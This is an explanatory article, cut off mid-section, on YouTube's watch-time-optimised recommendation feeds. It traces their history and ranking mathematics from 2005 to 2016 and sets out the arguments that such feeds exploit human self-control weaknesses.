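# YouTube's engagement-optimised recommendation feeds and whether they exploit human cognitive weak points

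## What YouTube's feeds are, and what it would mean for them to exploit a weakness

YouTube is Google's online video service. Viewers can search for a particular video, but most of what they see is chosen by a recommender system, software that selects a few videos out of many millions to show each viewer next. A recommendation feed is a list or stream of videos that this software fills. For years YouTube's engineers trained the software chiefly to raise engagement, meaning any recorded behaviour that shows use, and above all watch time, the minutes people spend viewing. Critics argue that a system trained this way will find and use weaknesses in human self-control. YouTube says it aims to give viewers value. The dispute has moved from conference talks and academic papers into the courts, where a 2026 trial ended in a verdict against the company.

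### The feeds

YouTube's home page shows videos as titles and still images, and the selection differs from person to person. When a viewer chooses a video, a further list, "Up next", appears beside or below the player. When the video ends, autoplay starts another one unless the viewer stops it. Shorts, the feed of brief vertical videos, shows one full-screen video at a time instead of a list. Swiping brings up the next video, and the feed has no set end. YouTube also sends phone notifications to people who are not using it, alerting them to a new upload or a video that the software has matched to their history.

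Children watch YouTube in three settings. YouTube Kids is a separate app for children aged 12 and under, with a filtered catalogue and parental controls. A supervised account lets a child under 13 use the main service within limits that a parent sets. The main service otherwise has a minimum age of 13, but younger children can easily use it on a parent's phone or the family television.

Older children do most of their YouTube viewing outside the children's app. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), a study by the UK media regulator Ofcom, used software on phones, tablets or computers to track 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each between October 2025 and March 2026. Of those aged 8 to 12, 90% visited the main YouTube service and 14% visited YouTube Kids. Visitors to the main service averaged 55 minutes a day on it, and visitors to the Kids app averaged 30. The software could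 not distinguish supervised accounts from ordinary ones, and the study included no children under eight, who may well use the Kids app more often than the main service.

### Who watches, and for how long

In the United States, 84% of adults use YouTube and 70% use Facebook, the next most used platform. Bonnett (2026), in *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*, reported these figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 people. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found the same share for YouTube a year earlier. A companion survey that year found that about half of adults visited YouTube at least once a day and 33% visited several times a day.

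Malay Mail's *Scroll, stream, repeat* (2025) reported Ofcom's estimate that Britons watched YouTube for 51 minutes a day in 2025 on phones, tablets and computers. Ofcom (2026) later put viewing at home at 41 minutes per person per day, up from 33 in 2022. Television sets accounted for 19 of the 41 minutes, up from 9 in 2022. Neither figure is a full total, because the first leaves out televisions and the second leaves out viewing away from home or over a mobile network.

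In Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, 85% of American parents surveyed in 2025 said their child aged 12 or under watches YouTube, and 51% said the child watches it daily. For children under two, the shares were 62% and 35%, up from 45% and 24% in 2020. Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) put total screen time for American children aged eight and under at about two and a half hours a day. That total had held steady, while short-form video, including Shorts, made up a growing share of it.

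Enders Analysis' *YouTube and kids* (2025) estimated that YouTube accounts for around 44% of children's viewing in Britain. Half of British children aged 4 to 15 now watch it on a television each week, up from 38% in 2022, according to the national audience-measurement body's figures in *UK Broadcasters Attract “Sizeable Audiences on YouTube” Says Barb* (Meier, 2026). In Pew Research Center's survey of 1,458 American teenagers, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), roughly nine in ten used YouTube, three-quarters used it daily, and about one in five said they were on it "almost constantly".

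In Ofcom's tracking study, 8-to-14-year-olds who used YouTube spent a mean of 52 minutes a day on it, but the heaviest quarter averaged 2 hours 38 minutes and the lightest quarter one minute. The heaviest quarter therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total time. Use also fell with age, from 1 hour 15 minutes among users aged eight and nine to 37 minutes among those aged 13 and 14. If the feeds do harm through the amount of time spent watching, a small group of heavy viewers, many of them young, would bear most of it, and a study of the average viewer could miss it.

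### How the software chooses

YouTube has too many videos to evaluate each one in detail every time someone opens the app, so its recommender works in two stages. The first, candidate generation, picks a few hundred videos that might suit the viewer, using fairly rough evidence such as what people with similar histories watched. The second, ranking, scores each of these using much more detail about the viewer and the video, then sorts them by score.

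The score depends on the objective, the quantity that engineers train the system to predict or raise. Suppose that one in ten viewers of a certain kind would click on a documentary and watch for twelve minutes, while three in ten would click on a prank clip and watch for two. Each showing of the documentary would then produce an average of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 minutes of viewing, and each showing of the clip 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A system whose objective is clicks would rank the clip first, while one whose objective is minutes watched would rank the documentary first. YouTube moved from clicks towards minutes watched in 2012.

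Neither sum includes value to the viewer, because engineers can't measure it. They have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Watch time is often a reasonable proxy, since people abandon videos that bore them. But it fails when the minutes watched don't reflect the value to the viewer. For example, someone who has fallen asleep while autoplay runs adds to watch time just as an absorbed viewer does.

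YouTube's guidance to video creators lists two goals for its recommendation system: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". YouTube no longer describes the system as simply counting minutes watched. The system uses what people click, ignore or dismiss, how long and how much of a video they watch, their likes, shares and comments, and their answers to surveys. It also takes account of the device, the time of day and the viewer's past habits. Engineers call survey answers, likes and clicks on "Not interested" satisfaction signals, which are evidence of what people thought of a video as well as how long they watched it. The guidance does not give the weight of each signal, and the weights matter a great deal, because a ranking formula that gave surveys a small weight and minutes watched a large one would behave almost like one that used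 minutes alone.

According to the same guidance for creators, "the algorithm follows the audience". This is true in the sense that the system responds to what the audience does, but what a person does at midnight can differ from what they would have chosen at noon.

### What a minute is worth

YouTube earns most of its money from advertising. It sells advertisers places before, during and between videos, so its income depends roughly on three quantities:

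advertising revenue = minutes watched × adverts per minute × average price per advert

If the last two stay constant, 10% more viewing brings in 10% more money. This gives YouTube a commercial reason to care about watch time, whether or not viewers are glad of the extra minutes.

YouTube's revenue does not depend only on how long people watch. It can earn more by showing more adverts in the same hour, and an advert in a long video may sell for a different price from one between Shorts. Subscribers who pay to avoid adverts bring in no extra money when they watch for another evening, although heavy viewers have more reason to keep subscribing. A viewer who comes to resent the app and deletes it no longer brings in advertising revenue, so a company planning years ahead has some reason to avoid viewing that people regret. But if people regret their evenings and come back anyway, advertising income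 gives the company little reason to change this.

### What "exploit" has to mean

A cognitive weak point is a regular feature of human judgement or self-control that can lead people to act against what they want on reflection. For example, people tend to go along with whatever happens if they do nothing, and autoplay starts another video unless they stop it. They also tend to give far more weight to pleasure now than to harm later, which can lead them to watch one more video instead of going to bed early. People have a self-control problem if, for such reasons, they use something more than they planned or would choose in advance.

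A feed exploits a weak point if it uses that weakness to increase viewing time at the expense of what the viewer wants on reflection. The last condition is needed because a feed that is very good at finding videos people love also increases viewing time, and nobody would call that exploitation.

This standard is harder to apply to small children. A four-year-old has no settled plan for the afternoon to compare the viewing with, so in practice the standard has to rely on the parents' wishes or some judgement of the child's interests. Children's use does not always match their parents' wishes. In Pew Research Center's survey, one parent in five thought their child spent too much time on a tablet and 16% thought so of smartphones, while 37% considered the time on smartphones about right.

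People who accuse YouTube of exploiting its viewers may be making any of these claims, and often run them together:

1. The feed leads people to watch more than they want on reflection.
2. The ranking system has learned to produce that effect, whether or not anyone meant it to.
3. The company's staff knew of the effect or intended it.

Evidence that viewing is unwanted has to come from viewers. Researchers can ask people whether they regret their time on YouTube, or compare the minutes they planned to watch with the minutes they watched. Neither method shows that the feed is responsible, since the same people might have stayed up just as late watching television. To test the feed's effect, researchers need an experiment in which they turn off autoplay or recommendations for a random group of viewers, or offer them a limit they can set in advance, and see how their viewing changes and whether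 they prefer the result. Counts of use are weaker evidence. Ofcom found that 49% of British 8-to-14-year-olds visited YouTube at least once a month between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., but it counted any visit of just over one second, and those hours made up about 4 of the 52 minutes that young users spent on the service each day.

YouTube's ranking system could learn to exploit a weakness without any engineer having thought about it. Suppose that tired people, shown a certain kind of video late at night, tend to let it run and then watch another. The records contain the hour and the minutes watched. A model trained on them to predict watch time will score that kind of video higher at that hour, even though nobody wrote a rule about tired people and the data doesn't record who is tired. YouTube lists the time of day and past habits among its inputs, so this mechanism is possible, but that doesn't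 establish whether it operates or how strongly. Relevant evidence includes engineers' papers on the ranking objective, trials that give similar viewers feeds ranked for different objectives, and sock-puppet audits, in which researchers set up automated accounts with chosen viewing histories and record what YouTube recommends to them. An audit can show which way the recommendations lean, but not whether they keep people up late.

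The feed could also cause unwanted viewing without the software learning anything. Designers chose autoplay and the endless stream of Shorts, which would remove natural stopping points even if the software picked videos at random.

Evidence of what staff knew or intended comes from emails, presentations, test results and sworn testimony. Knowledge and intention need separate proof. A team that saw a test lengthen unwanted viewing and released the feature anyway knew of the effect, but it intended the effect only if it set out to lengthen that viewing. A target of more watch time does not prove either by itself, because staff may have believed that viewers who watched more were happier. A damning email also does not prove that the feed works as the email's writer supposed, because people boast about their products and are sometimes wrong about them.

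Long viewing alone proves none of this. A man with a dripping tap might search YouTube for a repair video at ten on a Friday night, follow "Up next" to a video about tools and then several about replacing the whole fitting, and stop at one in the morning. He has nothing to get up for, he fixes the tap on Saturday, and he would happily spend the evening that way again. His neighbour watches the same videos over the same three hours, but she had meant to watch one and be asleep by half past ten because she has an early shift.

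YouTube's records of the two sessions are identical. Only the neighbour watched more than she wanted, and a researcher would have to ask her to learn that. Even then, the researcher could not tell from her three hours of viewing whether the ranking system had come to favour videos that keep tired people up or had merely shown good plumbing videos to someone who could not stop. They also could not tell what anyone at Google knew. A short session can be unwanted too, since a student who spends ten minutes on Shorts during a lecture they wanted to hear may have wanted none of that viewing.

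## From 2005 to 2017: from counting clicks to predicting minutes watched

For its first few years after 2005, YouTube had almost no personalised feed. Its home page showed everybody much the same popular videos. Few people watched videos from there, and most viewing began with a search or a link on another site. In a later history of the recommendations, written for YouTube, the engineer Cristos Goodrow gave the example of someone who mostly watched cooking videos and opened the site in 2008. The home page would have offered that person sports and music clips because those had the most views.

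### Videos that people watched together

By 2010 part of the home page depended on each viewer's own history. Davidson, Liebald, Liu and colleagues, engineers at Google, described the method in *The YouTube Video Recommendation System* (2010). The software went through records of viewing and counted, for every pair of videos, how many sessions included both. A session was usually a period of 24 hours. Raw counts favour famous videos, since almost anything shares some viewers with a hit, so the engineers divided each count by the popularity of the two videos. In its simplest form the score was:

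relatedness of two videos = sessions with both ÷ (sessions with the first × sessions with the second)

Suppose a video on tying knots appears in 1,000 sessions. It shares 50 of them with a sailing video that appears in 2,000 sessions, and 200 with a pop song that appears in a million. The song is more closely related by raw count. But the score is 50 ÷ (1,000 × 2,000) = 0.000025 for the sailing video and 200 ÷ (1,000 × 1,000,000) = 0.0000002 for the song, so the sailing video's score is 125 times higher.

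To fill a viewer's page, the software started with the videos that person had watched, liked or saved and found the videos most closely related to them. It then added videos related to those, because the first step alone tended to produce videos too similar to the ones it started with. It ranked the results by video quality and how well they matched the viewer's history, and limited how many could come from one channel. Linden (2011), in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, pointed out that this was a variation on a method Amazon had developed in 1998.

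The recommendations worked well by the measures used at the time. Davidson and colleagues reported that they drew about 60% of clicks on videos from the home page, and that people clicked them about twice as often as videos in a list of the most viewed. The team also tracked session length and "long" clicks, which led someone to watch a substantial part of the video. Google's engineers therefore knew by 2010 that a click didn't always lead to much viewing, but for a while the company kept treating views as the main sign of success.

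### What a click rewards

Goodrow came to YouTube from Google's product search in February 2011 and took charge of search and recommendations. That year the company launched a machine-learning recommendation system whose objective was to increase views, and views rose sharply. Goodrow, speaking to Tandon of the Indian magazine Businessworld, compared the system to a rocket booster that would speed the product up in whatever direction the engineers pointed it.

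YouTube had optimised its recommender for views. People choose a video from its title and a still image, and a view counts whether or not the video delivers what the title promised. In one session that Goodrow's team examined, a viewer had searched for a boxing match. The top result had a still of the fight, but the video showed someone talking about it. The viewer gave up after a minute or less, tried another, and clicked on four videos before finding the match. YouTube recorded each of these views as a success, although a good recommender would have produced only one.

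A system trained on such records learns to show people more obstacles of this kind. Creators (YouTube's word for people who make and upload videos) had an incentive to supply them, because advertising paid according to views. When YouTube explained its policy change to creators in August 2012, it described the old policy with a joke about "cleavage thumbnails".

The software was already using a human weakness, in this case curiosity about a picture. The trick was fairly crude, since the viewer noticed it within a minute and left annoyed. It was also detectable in the records, which showed how soon people left.

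### The switch of March 2012

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, other things being equal, YouTube should aim to increase the time people spent watching. He and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, tell the story in *Stretch*, a chapter of the investor John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

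Many colleagues disliked the idea. Google's search engine was meant to send people to the right page as fast as possible, but an engineer was now proposing to keep them on YouTube for longer. The change would also reduce views, the number that staff and creators cared about most. It would reduce revenue at first too, because YouTube showed adverts only before videos and fewer starts meant fewer adverts.

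Goodrow answered with a hypothetical example in which someone searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but may or may not leave the viewer able to tie one. Colleagues from Google's search team wanted to rank the short video first, while Goodrow wanted the long one first. He said people who only wanted the instructions could still pick the short video, but YouTube's job was to keep people "engaged and hanging out with us".

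Goodrow justified measuring minutes by telling Tandon that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. Time spent is sensible evidence of value, though it can mislead in particular cases. In *Stretch*, he makes the much stronger claim that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two minutes of it, than all of a one-minute video. If that were true by definition, no survey or experiment could count against it. The claim may also fail for the person searching for help with a bow tie, who probably has a party to get to and may be late if the video spends nine extra minutes on jokes.

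Goodrow took six months to win the argument. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), dated 12 March, compared choosing videos by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it. The new ranking went live on 15 March, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Business Insider, in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), that he had swung between pride and panic until the figures showed as many visitors as before and a significant rise in watch time. By May average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. In October YouTube extended the change to search results and announced that early tests had produced "less clicking, more watching".

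Some creators lost most of their audience overnight. One called to say he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow felt bad for him but said the man's videos had been misleading. He also said most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear.

Nearly all of this comes from Goodrow, who had proposed the change and was judging its success. The basic pattern is believable, since views would fall and minutes watched would rise if people had stopped clicking on videos they did not want. But the same would happen if the system simply favoured longer videos, whether or not viewers preferred the result. YouTube did not publish a comparison of how people felt about their viewing before and after the change.

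In its August post, YouTube explained to creators how to do well under the new ranking. Some had started making shorter videos, hoping that more people would reach the end. YouTube told them this would not help, because it wanted to lengthen the whole viewing session, and a short video might add little to that even if people finished it. Others had padded their videos, which could also fail, because viewers leave a comedy sketch that drags. The company promised better statistics on watch time and advised creators to make videos that people wanted to watch.

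The same post described a broader objective than "minutes watched" suggests. YouTube was now choosing suggestions for the viewing time they would add "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", so a video could be recommended because it led people to watch others. This is convenient for a viewer with a free evening, but it also meant that YouTube was judging its suggestions partly by how well they kept someone watching who had planned to see only one video, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it that way.

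### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders met in Los Angeles, where Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of the company, announced a target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The executives had settled on that deadline just before he went on stage, because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 "sounded weird".

The chapter in Doerr's book calls this a tenfold increase. YouTube had reported over four billion hours of viewing a month that summer, or over 130 million a day, so the true increase was closer to sevenfold. Even that required viewing to grow by about 65% a year for four years. Mehrotra made it sound more modest by noting that a billion hours was less than a fifth of the time the world spent watching television.

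Google sets goals by a method called objectives and key results, which attaches a few measurable results to each aim. For YouTube, the objective was the billion hours. The key results printed in *Stretch*, with the numbers blanked out, set growth targets for the search team, the main app and viewing on televisions. Another key result was to "grow kids' engagement and gaming watch time". YouTube's leaders therefore planned to get some of the hours from children's viewing, more than two years before the company launched an app for children.

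The goal headed the annual presentation of priorities from 2013 to 2016. After Wojcicki arrived, Goodrow's name appeared beside the target at every weekly staff meeting, with a green, yellow or red bar. He had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the target, and he checked the graph every day, including on holiday. From the moment they set the goal, he says, "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube, like other parts of its parent company, used such measures in deciding staff pay as well as how to build software.

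Growth was behind schedule when Wojcicki took over in February 2014. Goodrow brought 46 slides to their first long meeting and told her by the fifth that they needed to catch up. Wojcicki also had to defend the goal to Google's server managers, who wanted to renegotiate the large amount of capacity YouTube had reserved. She put them off for three months, by which time she had better figures to show.

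By 2016, engineers were looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and they found around 150 that year. If each had added 0.2% and the gains had compounded, viewing would have risen by about 35%. YouTube passed a billion hours of viewing a day in October 2016. Goodrow (2017) announced this the following February in *You know what's cool?*, presenting it as a measure of how much people enjoyed the site.

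Choosing changes this way can favour unwanted viewing even if no engineer intends it. A team tries a change on some viewers, compares their minutes watched with everyone else's, and keeps the change if the minutes rise. Unless someone measures something besides minutes, the team will keep a change that makes it harder for tired people to stop, just as it would keep one that helps people find better videos. The published accounts don't include a count of either kind among the 150 changes.

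YouTube sometimes accepted a loss of watch time. It stopped recommending what Goodrow calls trashy, tabloid-style videos, such as one titled "World's Worst Parents" with a picture of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent. YouTube kept it, and after three months watch time in the test group had risen above its old level. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube's leaders would sacrifice anything for watch time. It also shows that a short test could be misleading even about watch time, since a team that relied on the three-week result would have dropped the policy.

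Wojcicki calls the goal "a religion at YouTube" and feared that something so black and white could do damage if nobody managed it properly. Daily watch time is the number of people who watch on a given day multiplied by the average time each spends watching, and she preferred to raise it by attracting new viewers. The company had been doing better at increasing the average time, she says, because that was easier, but research suggested more room for growth in finding new viewers than "in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much".

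According to figures Goodrow gave Tandon in 2015, total hours watched had risen 60% in a year and the number of daily viewers had risen 40%. Time per daily viewer had therefore risen about 14% (1.6 / 1.4). Most of the growth came from more people watching on a given day, though 14% more time per viewer is still a lot for one year. Viewing sessions on phones had lengthened by more than half, to over 40 minutes.

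In April 2019, Bloomberg gave a less flattering account. It reported that people inside the company had warned about extreme and misleading videos, but that Wojcicki and other executives could not or would not act because they were too focused on raising viewing time and other kinds of engagement. Doerr's chapter is a success story in a book that recommends this way of setting goals, and Bloomberg's investigation relied partly on people who had worked under Wojcicki. The two accounts differ on how much harm the goal did, but both describe a company that put watch time first. Goodrow testified about the goal at the 2026 trial.

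### Autoplay becomes the default

Until late 2014, a YouTube video normally ended with a grid of suggestions, and nothing more played until the viewer picked one. Playlists played through automatically, but a person had compiled them and the viewer had chosen to start one. Tubefilter's *YouTube Tests Autoplay Feature For Next-Up Suggested Videos* (2014) described a trial in which YouTube replaced the grid with an "up next" message and then played the next video. The feature was on by default for a small number of users. A spokesperson said that YouTube was always experimenting with ways to help people find videos that mattered to them, and would decide on a wider release after seeing the response. Most readers who commented on TechCrunch's report of the test disliked the idea.

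In 2015, YouTube turned on autoplay for all desktop users. Beck, in *Autoplay Is Now The Default For YouTube Videos*, saw this as a likely response to Facebook, whose autoplaying videos were getting more than three billion views a day. Android Authority (2016) reported that autoplay reached the Android app in May 2016, also on by default and with a switch to turn it off. YouTube has since turned it off by default for users aged 13 to 17, but it remains on by default for adults, according to the help page *Autoplay videos*.

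The trial began while the company was struggling to catch up with its billion-hour target. The timing suggests a connection, but none of these accounts reports one. The design matters more than the timing, because it changed what happened when a viewer did nothing. The feature removed no options, and people who dislike hunting for the next video may well be grateful for it. Testing whether it makes people watch more than they want requires experiments, which researchers ran only years later.

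Autoplay also weakened the original argument for watch time. Goodrow had reasoned that how people spend their time shows what they value, because they could spend it on something else. Watch time is weaker evidence of this when a video starts without the viewer choosing it.

### How the 2016 system found its candidates

In September 2016, a month before the company reached its goal, three Google engineers published *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), the fullest account YouTube had given of its recommendation software. The paper described two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. The first network generated candidate videos and the second ranked them. YouTube has since replaced much of this design, but it is the version whose arithmetic the public can follow from a viewer's click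 to a video's place in the list.

The first network treated recommendation as a guessing game: given what this person has done so far, which of about a million videos will they watch next? It represented each viewer by a list of numbers, *u*, and each video by a list of the same length, *v*. To compare a viewer with a video, it multiplied the matching numbers and added up the results, written *u·v*. It then turned these totals into probabilities:

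probability of watching video *i* = exp(*u·vᵢ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*u·vⱼ*) over all videos *j*

The exponential function makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. In a small example with two numbers per list and three videos, the viewer is (2, 1) and the videos are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so the totals are 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and the videos' probabilities round to 71%, 26% and 4%.

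The network calculated each viewer's list of numbers from the videos the person had recently watched, the words they had searched for, and details such as their location and device. During training, it adjusted the numbers for viewers and videos together so that it gave a higher probability to the video the person actually watched next. Comparing that video with a million alternatives for every example would have been too slow, so the engineers used a sample of several thousand. When someone opened the app, the software only had to find the few hundred videos whose numbers best matched the viewer's.

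YouTube's engineers trained the recommender on views from everywhere, including videos embedded in other websites, and not only on views of videos that YouTube had recommended. Otherwise, the recommender would be "overly biased towards exploitation", according to a passage reproduced in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). Engineers use "exploitation" to mean relying on options already known to do well instead of trying new ones, not taking advantage of viewers.

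They also took the same number of training examples from each user, because a system trained on raw totals would learn mostly from a small group of heavy viewers. This precaution applied to the first network, which picked the candidates. Predicted minutes watched still decided the order in which those candidates appeared.

### How it ranked them

The second network typically used hundreds of inputs for each candidate. The most useful described how the viewer had interacted with similar videos, such as how many they had watched from the same channel and how long ago they had last watched something on the same topic. If the viewer had ignored a video recently shown on the home page, that video moved down the list the next time the page loaded.

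Covington and colleagues did not rank videos by the chance of a click. They explained that doing so promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish, "whereas watch time better captures engagement". Their claim about engagement is narrower than Goodrow's claim about happiness.

YouTube's engineers wanted to predict the expected watch time per impression, an impression being one showing of a video's title and still to one viewer. Most impressions lead to no click and therefore no watch time. To predict the average, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Ordinary logistic regression weights every example equally, but the engineers weighted each clicked impression by the time the person then spent watching the video and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube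 via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, sets out the reasoning formally and notes that many readers of the engineers' paper had wondered why this works.

The proof is short. Take *N* impressions that look alike to the model. Viewers click on *k* of them and watch for times *T₁* to *Tₖ*, which add up to *S*. The model must give all *N* impressions the same number *p*, between 0 and 1. Training picks the *p* that makes this penalty as small as possible:

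penalty = −*S* × ln(*p*) − (*N* − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*)

The first term pushes *p* up, with a force that depends on the minutes watched. The second pushes it down, with a force that depends on the number of people who did not click. They balance where the slope of the penalty is zero:

*S* ÷ *p* = (*N* − *k*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the odds, which are *p* divided by 1 − *p*:

odds = *S* ÷ (*N* − *k*)

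The true average watch time per impression is *S* ÷ *N*. The odds have the same top line but a slightly smaller bottom line, because they leave out the clicked impressions. Dividing top and bottom by *N* shows how much difference that makes:

odds = (average watch time per impression) ÷ (1 − click rate)

When few impressions lead to a click, the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are close to the average watch time. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan et al., 2022) goes through the same steps and puts the click rate at around 1%, which would make the error about 1% too. Logistic regression produces a raw score whose exponential is the odds, so YouTube could use that exponential directly as a forecast of minutes watched.

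To see the effect on the order of a list, suppose that YouTube shows three videos 1,000 times each.

| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Learned odds | 50 ÷ 900 = 0.056 | 100 ÷ 980 = 0.102 | 80 ÷ 600 = 0.133 |

Video A gets five times as many clicks as B, so ranking by clicks would put A first. The weighted method ranks B well above A because people leave A after half a minute. For both videos, the odds are close to the true average. The method puts into mathematical form the change Goodrow wanted in 2012. A misleading picture can still attract clicks to a video, but they add little to its ranking if viewers leave.

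The shortcut fails for Video C, which two in five people click on and watch for twelve seconds. C gets fewer minutes per impression than B, but its learned odds are higher because leaving out 400 clicked impressions makes the denominator so much smaller. Click rates that high would have been rare on a home page full of still images. In a feed such as Shorts, every video plays automatically, so there are no unclicked impressions to count. *SWaT* (2024) makes this objection to using the method for short videos. Newer work on such feeds, including *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), starts instead from the watch time recorded for every video that appears, which can exceed the video's length if the viewer lets it repeat.

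Covington and colleagues also measured their models' errors in watch time. They compared pairs of videos shown to the same person, one clicked and one not. If the model had scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the time the person spent watching the clicked one as mispredicted. Their largest network mispredicted 34.6% of watch time, and a simple model without hidden layers mispredicted 41.6%. When they retrained the large network with equal weights, so that it learned to predict only clicks, the error grew by 4.1%.

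The final objective was "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression", and engineers kept adjusting it after live tests on viewers. The network learned which videos would keep a given viewer watching, but engineers decided which version of the network to keep. The paper and Goodrow's 150 changes suggest that people continued to tune the system, although Matt Gielen, who advised creators and wrote the Tubefilter article, concluded that people at YouTube would increasingly have no hand in it.

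The training target was also narrower than the 2012 policy. YouTube had told creators that it cared about the whole session, but the target counted only the minutes spent on the clicked video. The ranking network did not select videos as a sequence to keep someone watching. If the 2016 system favoured long sessions, it did so because the engineers kept changes that lengthened sessions in live tests, or because videos that people watched for a long time also tended to lead them to watch others.

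### What minutes leave out

The penalty that the ranking network minimised took account of how long viewers watched and nothing else about their experience. Five minutes that a viewer regretted counted the same as five minutes they were glad of. Adding more inputs about the viewer does not change this, because inputs only help the model predict minutes watched more accurately.

Suppose that video B gets 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing from 1,000 daytime impressions, but 20 clicks and 300 minutes from 1,000 impressions after midnight, because people are too tired to stop it. If the inputs reveal the hour, its odds at night rise from 0.102 to 0.306, and the formula has no term for lost sleep to offset the gain. Lost sleep would show up in YouTube's figures only if it made people watch less later and a live test ran long enough to detect the drop.

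The system also did not record what people had come for, so it could not tell a long stay that someone had planned from one that they had not. Watch time also favours long videos because they have more minutes to watch. Zhan and colleagues wrote their paper to correct for this bias. In his bow-tie example, Goodrow had treated the extra minutes as a reason to prefer the longer video.

Watch time was still an improvement on clicks. Ranking by it demoted clickbait, which viewers themselves resented, and used data that YouTube already had. But watch time reflected viewers' disappointment only if it made them stop watching.

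Goodrow later made much the same point in an account for YouTube, where he wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then, the company had been using viewers' survey answers in its recommendations since 2015, more than a year before the deadline for its billion-hour goal.

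## From 2013 to 2018: the argument that feeds use weaknesses in human self-control

While YouTube was working towards its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, writers outside the company were arguing that products designed to hold attention take advantage of weak self-control. Most wrote about phones and social media in general and used YouTube as one example among many. They drew on research into how computers can change behaviour and on an anthropologist's study of slot machines.

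### A recipe for habits

B. J. Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford University, published *Persuasive Technology*, a book about how designers could use computers to influence what people think and do, in 2002. Fogg writes on his website that most people ignored the book when it came out. He warned the US Federal Trade Commission about the dangers of future technologies in 2006, and in 2009 he turned to human behaviour more generally, especially health habits.

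His best-known idea, from 2007, is that people do something when they want to do it, find it easy enough and get a prompt at the same moment. On YouTube, a phone notification is a prompt, an appealing title makes people want to watch, and autoplay makes it easy to continue by starting the next video automatically. The same model applies to flossing and taking medicine. It can help explain why someone watched another video, but it doesn't show whether they would rather have stopped.

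Nir Eyal turned similar ideas into instructions for app designers in *Hooked* (2014), written with Ryan Hoover. *The Hooked Model*, an outline on his website Nir and Far, describes a loop with four phases: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment that makes the product more valuable to the user. A bored person might open YouTube, where they may or may not find something good, and subscribe to a channel. The subscription and viewing history improve the next recommendations, and the loop starts again. Fortune (2017) presented Eyal's model to business readers and cited YouTube, Facebook and Google as proof of how much a company could gain by capturing attention.

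In Nir and Far's *Want to hook your users*, Eyal called the variable rewards in his loop "a powerful inducement to creating compulsions", though he also said that designers who understood them could build products in their users' interests. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting addiction* describes his model as a rebranded account of how addiction works, and the word "hooked" as an attempt to make it respectable. Eyal's writing shows that people in the industry openly discussed designing for compulsion, but none of these sources shows that YouTube's engineers used his model.

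### The casino comparison

Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist at New York University, spent 15 years studying why people find it hard to leave video slot machines. She interviewed the industry's mathematicians, engineers and executives as well as the gamblers, some of whom played for 24 or even 48 hours at a stretch. Her book *Addiction by Design* came out in 2012.

Schüll found that heavy gamblers were often not playing to win. They wanted to reach what they called the machine zone, a trance in which they lost track of time and place. Quartz's *People like Facebook because it’s like gambling* soon applied the idea to social media. According to Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), Schüll traces the trance to a combination of four features:

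- solitude, which removes the social cues that tell people to stop
- bottomlessness, or the lack of any natural end
- speed, since people who play faster also play for longer
- teasing, which means giving people almost what they want

She noticed the same features in phone apps from the early 2010s. Her evidence about casinos is detailed, but extending it to YouTube relies on an analogy that suits some feeds better than others. The first three features are present when a teenager swipes through Shorts alone in bed, but solitude and speed are both missing when a family watches an hour-long documentary on the living-room television. A slot machine also takes the player's money repeatedly, while a YouTube viewer may get something worthwhile from every video.

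Adam Alter, a psychologist at the same university, discussed gambling, video games and phones together in *Irresistible* (2017), a popular book on behavioural addiction. He emphasised stopping cues, which are signals to move on to something else. A newspaper has a last page, and viewers of a weekly television series have to wait seven days for the next episode, but a feed has no such cue.

### Two former Google employees

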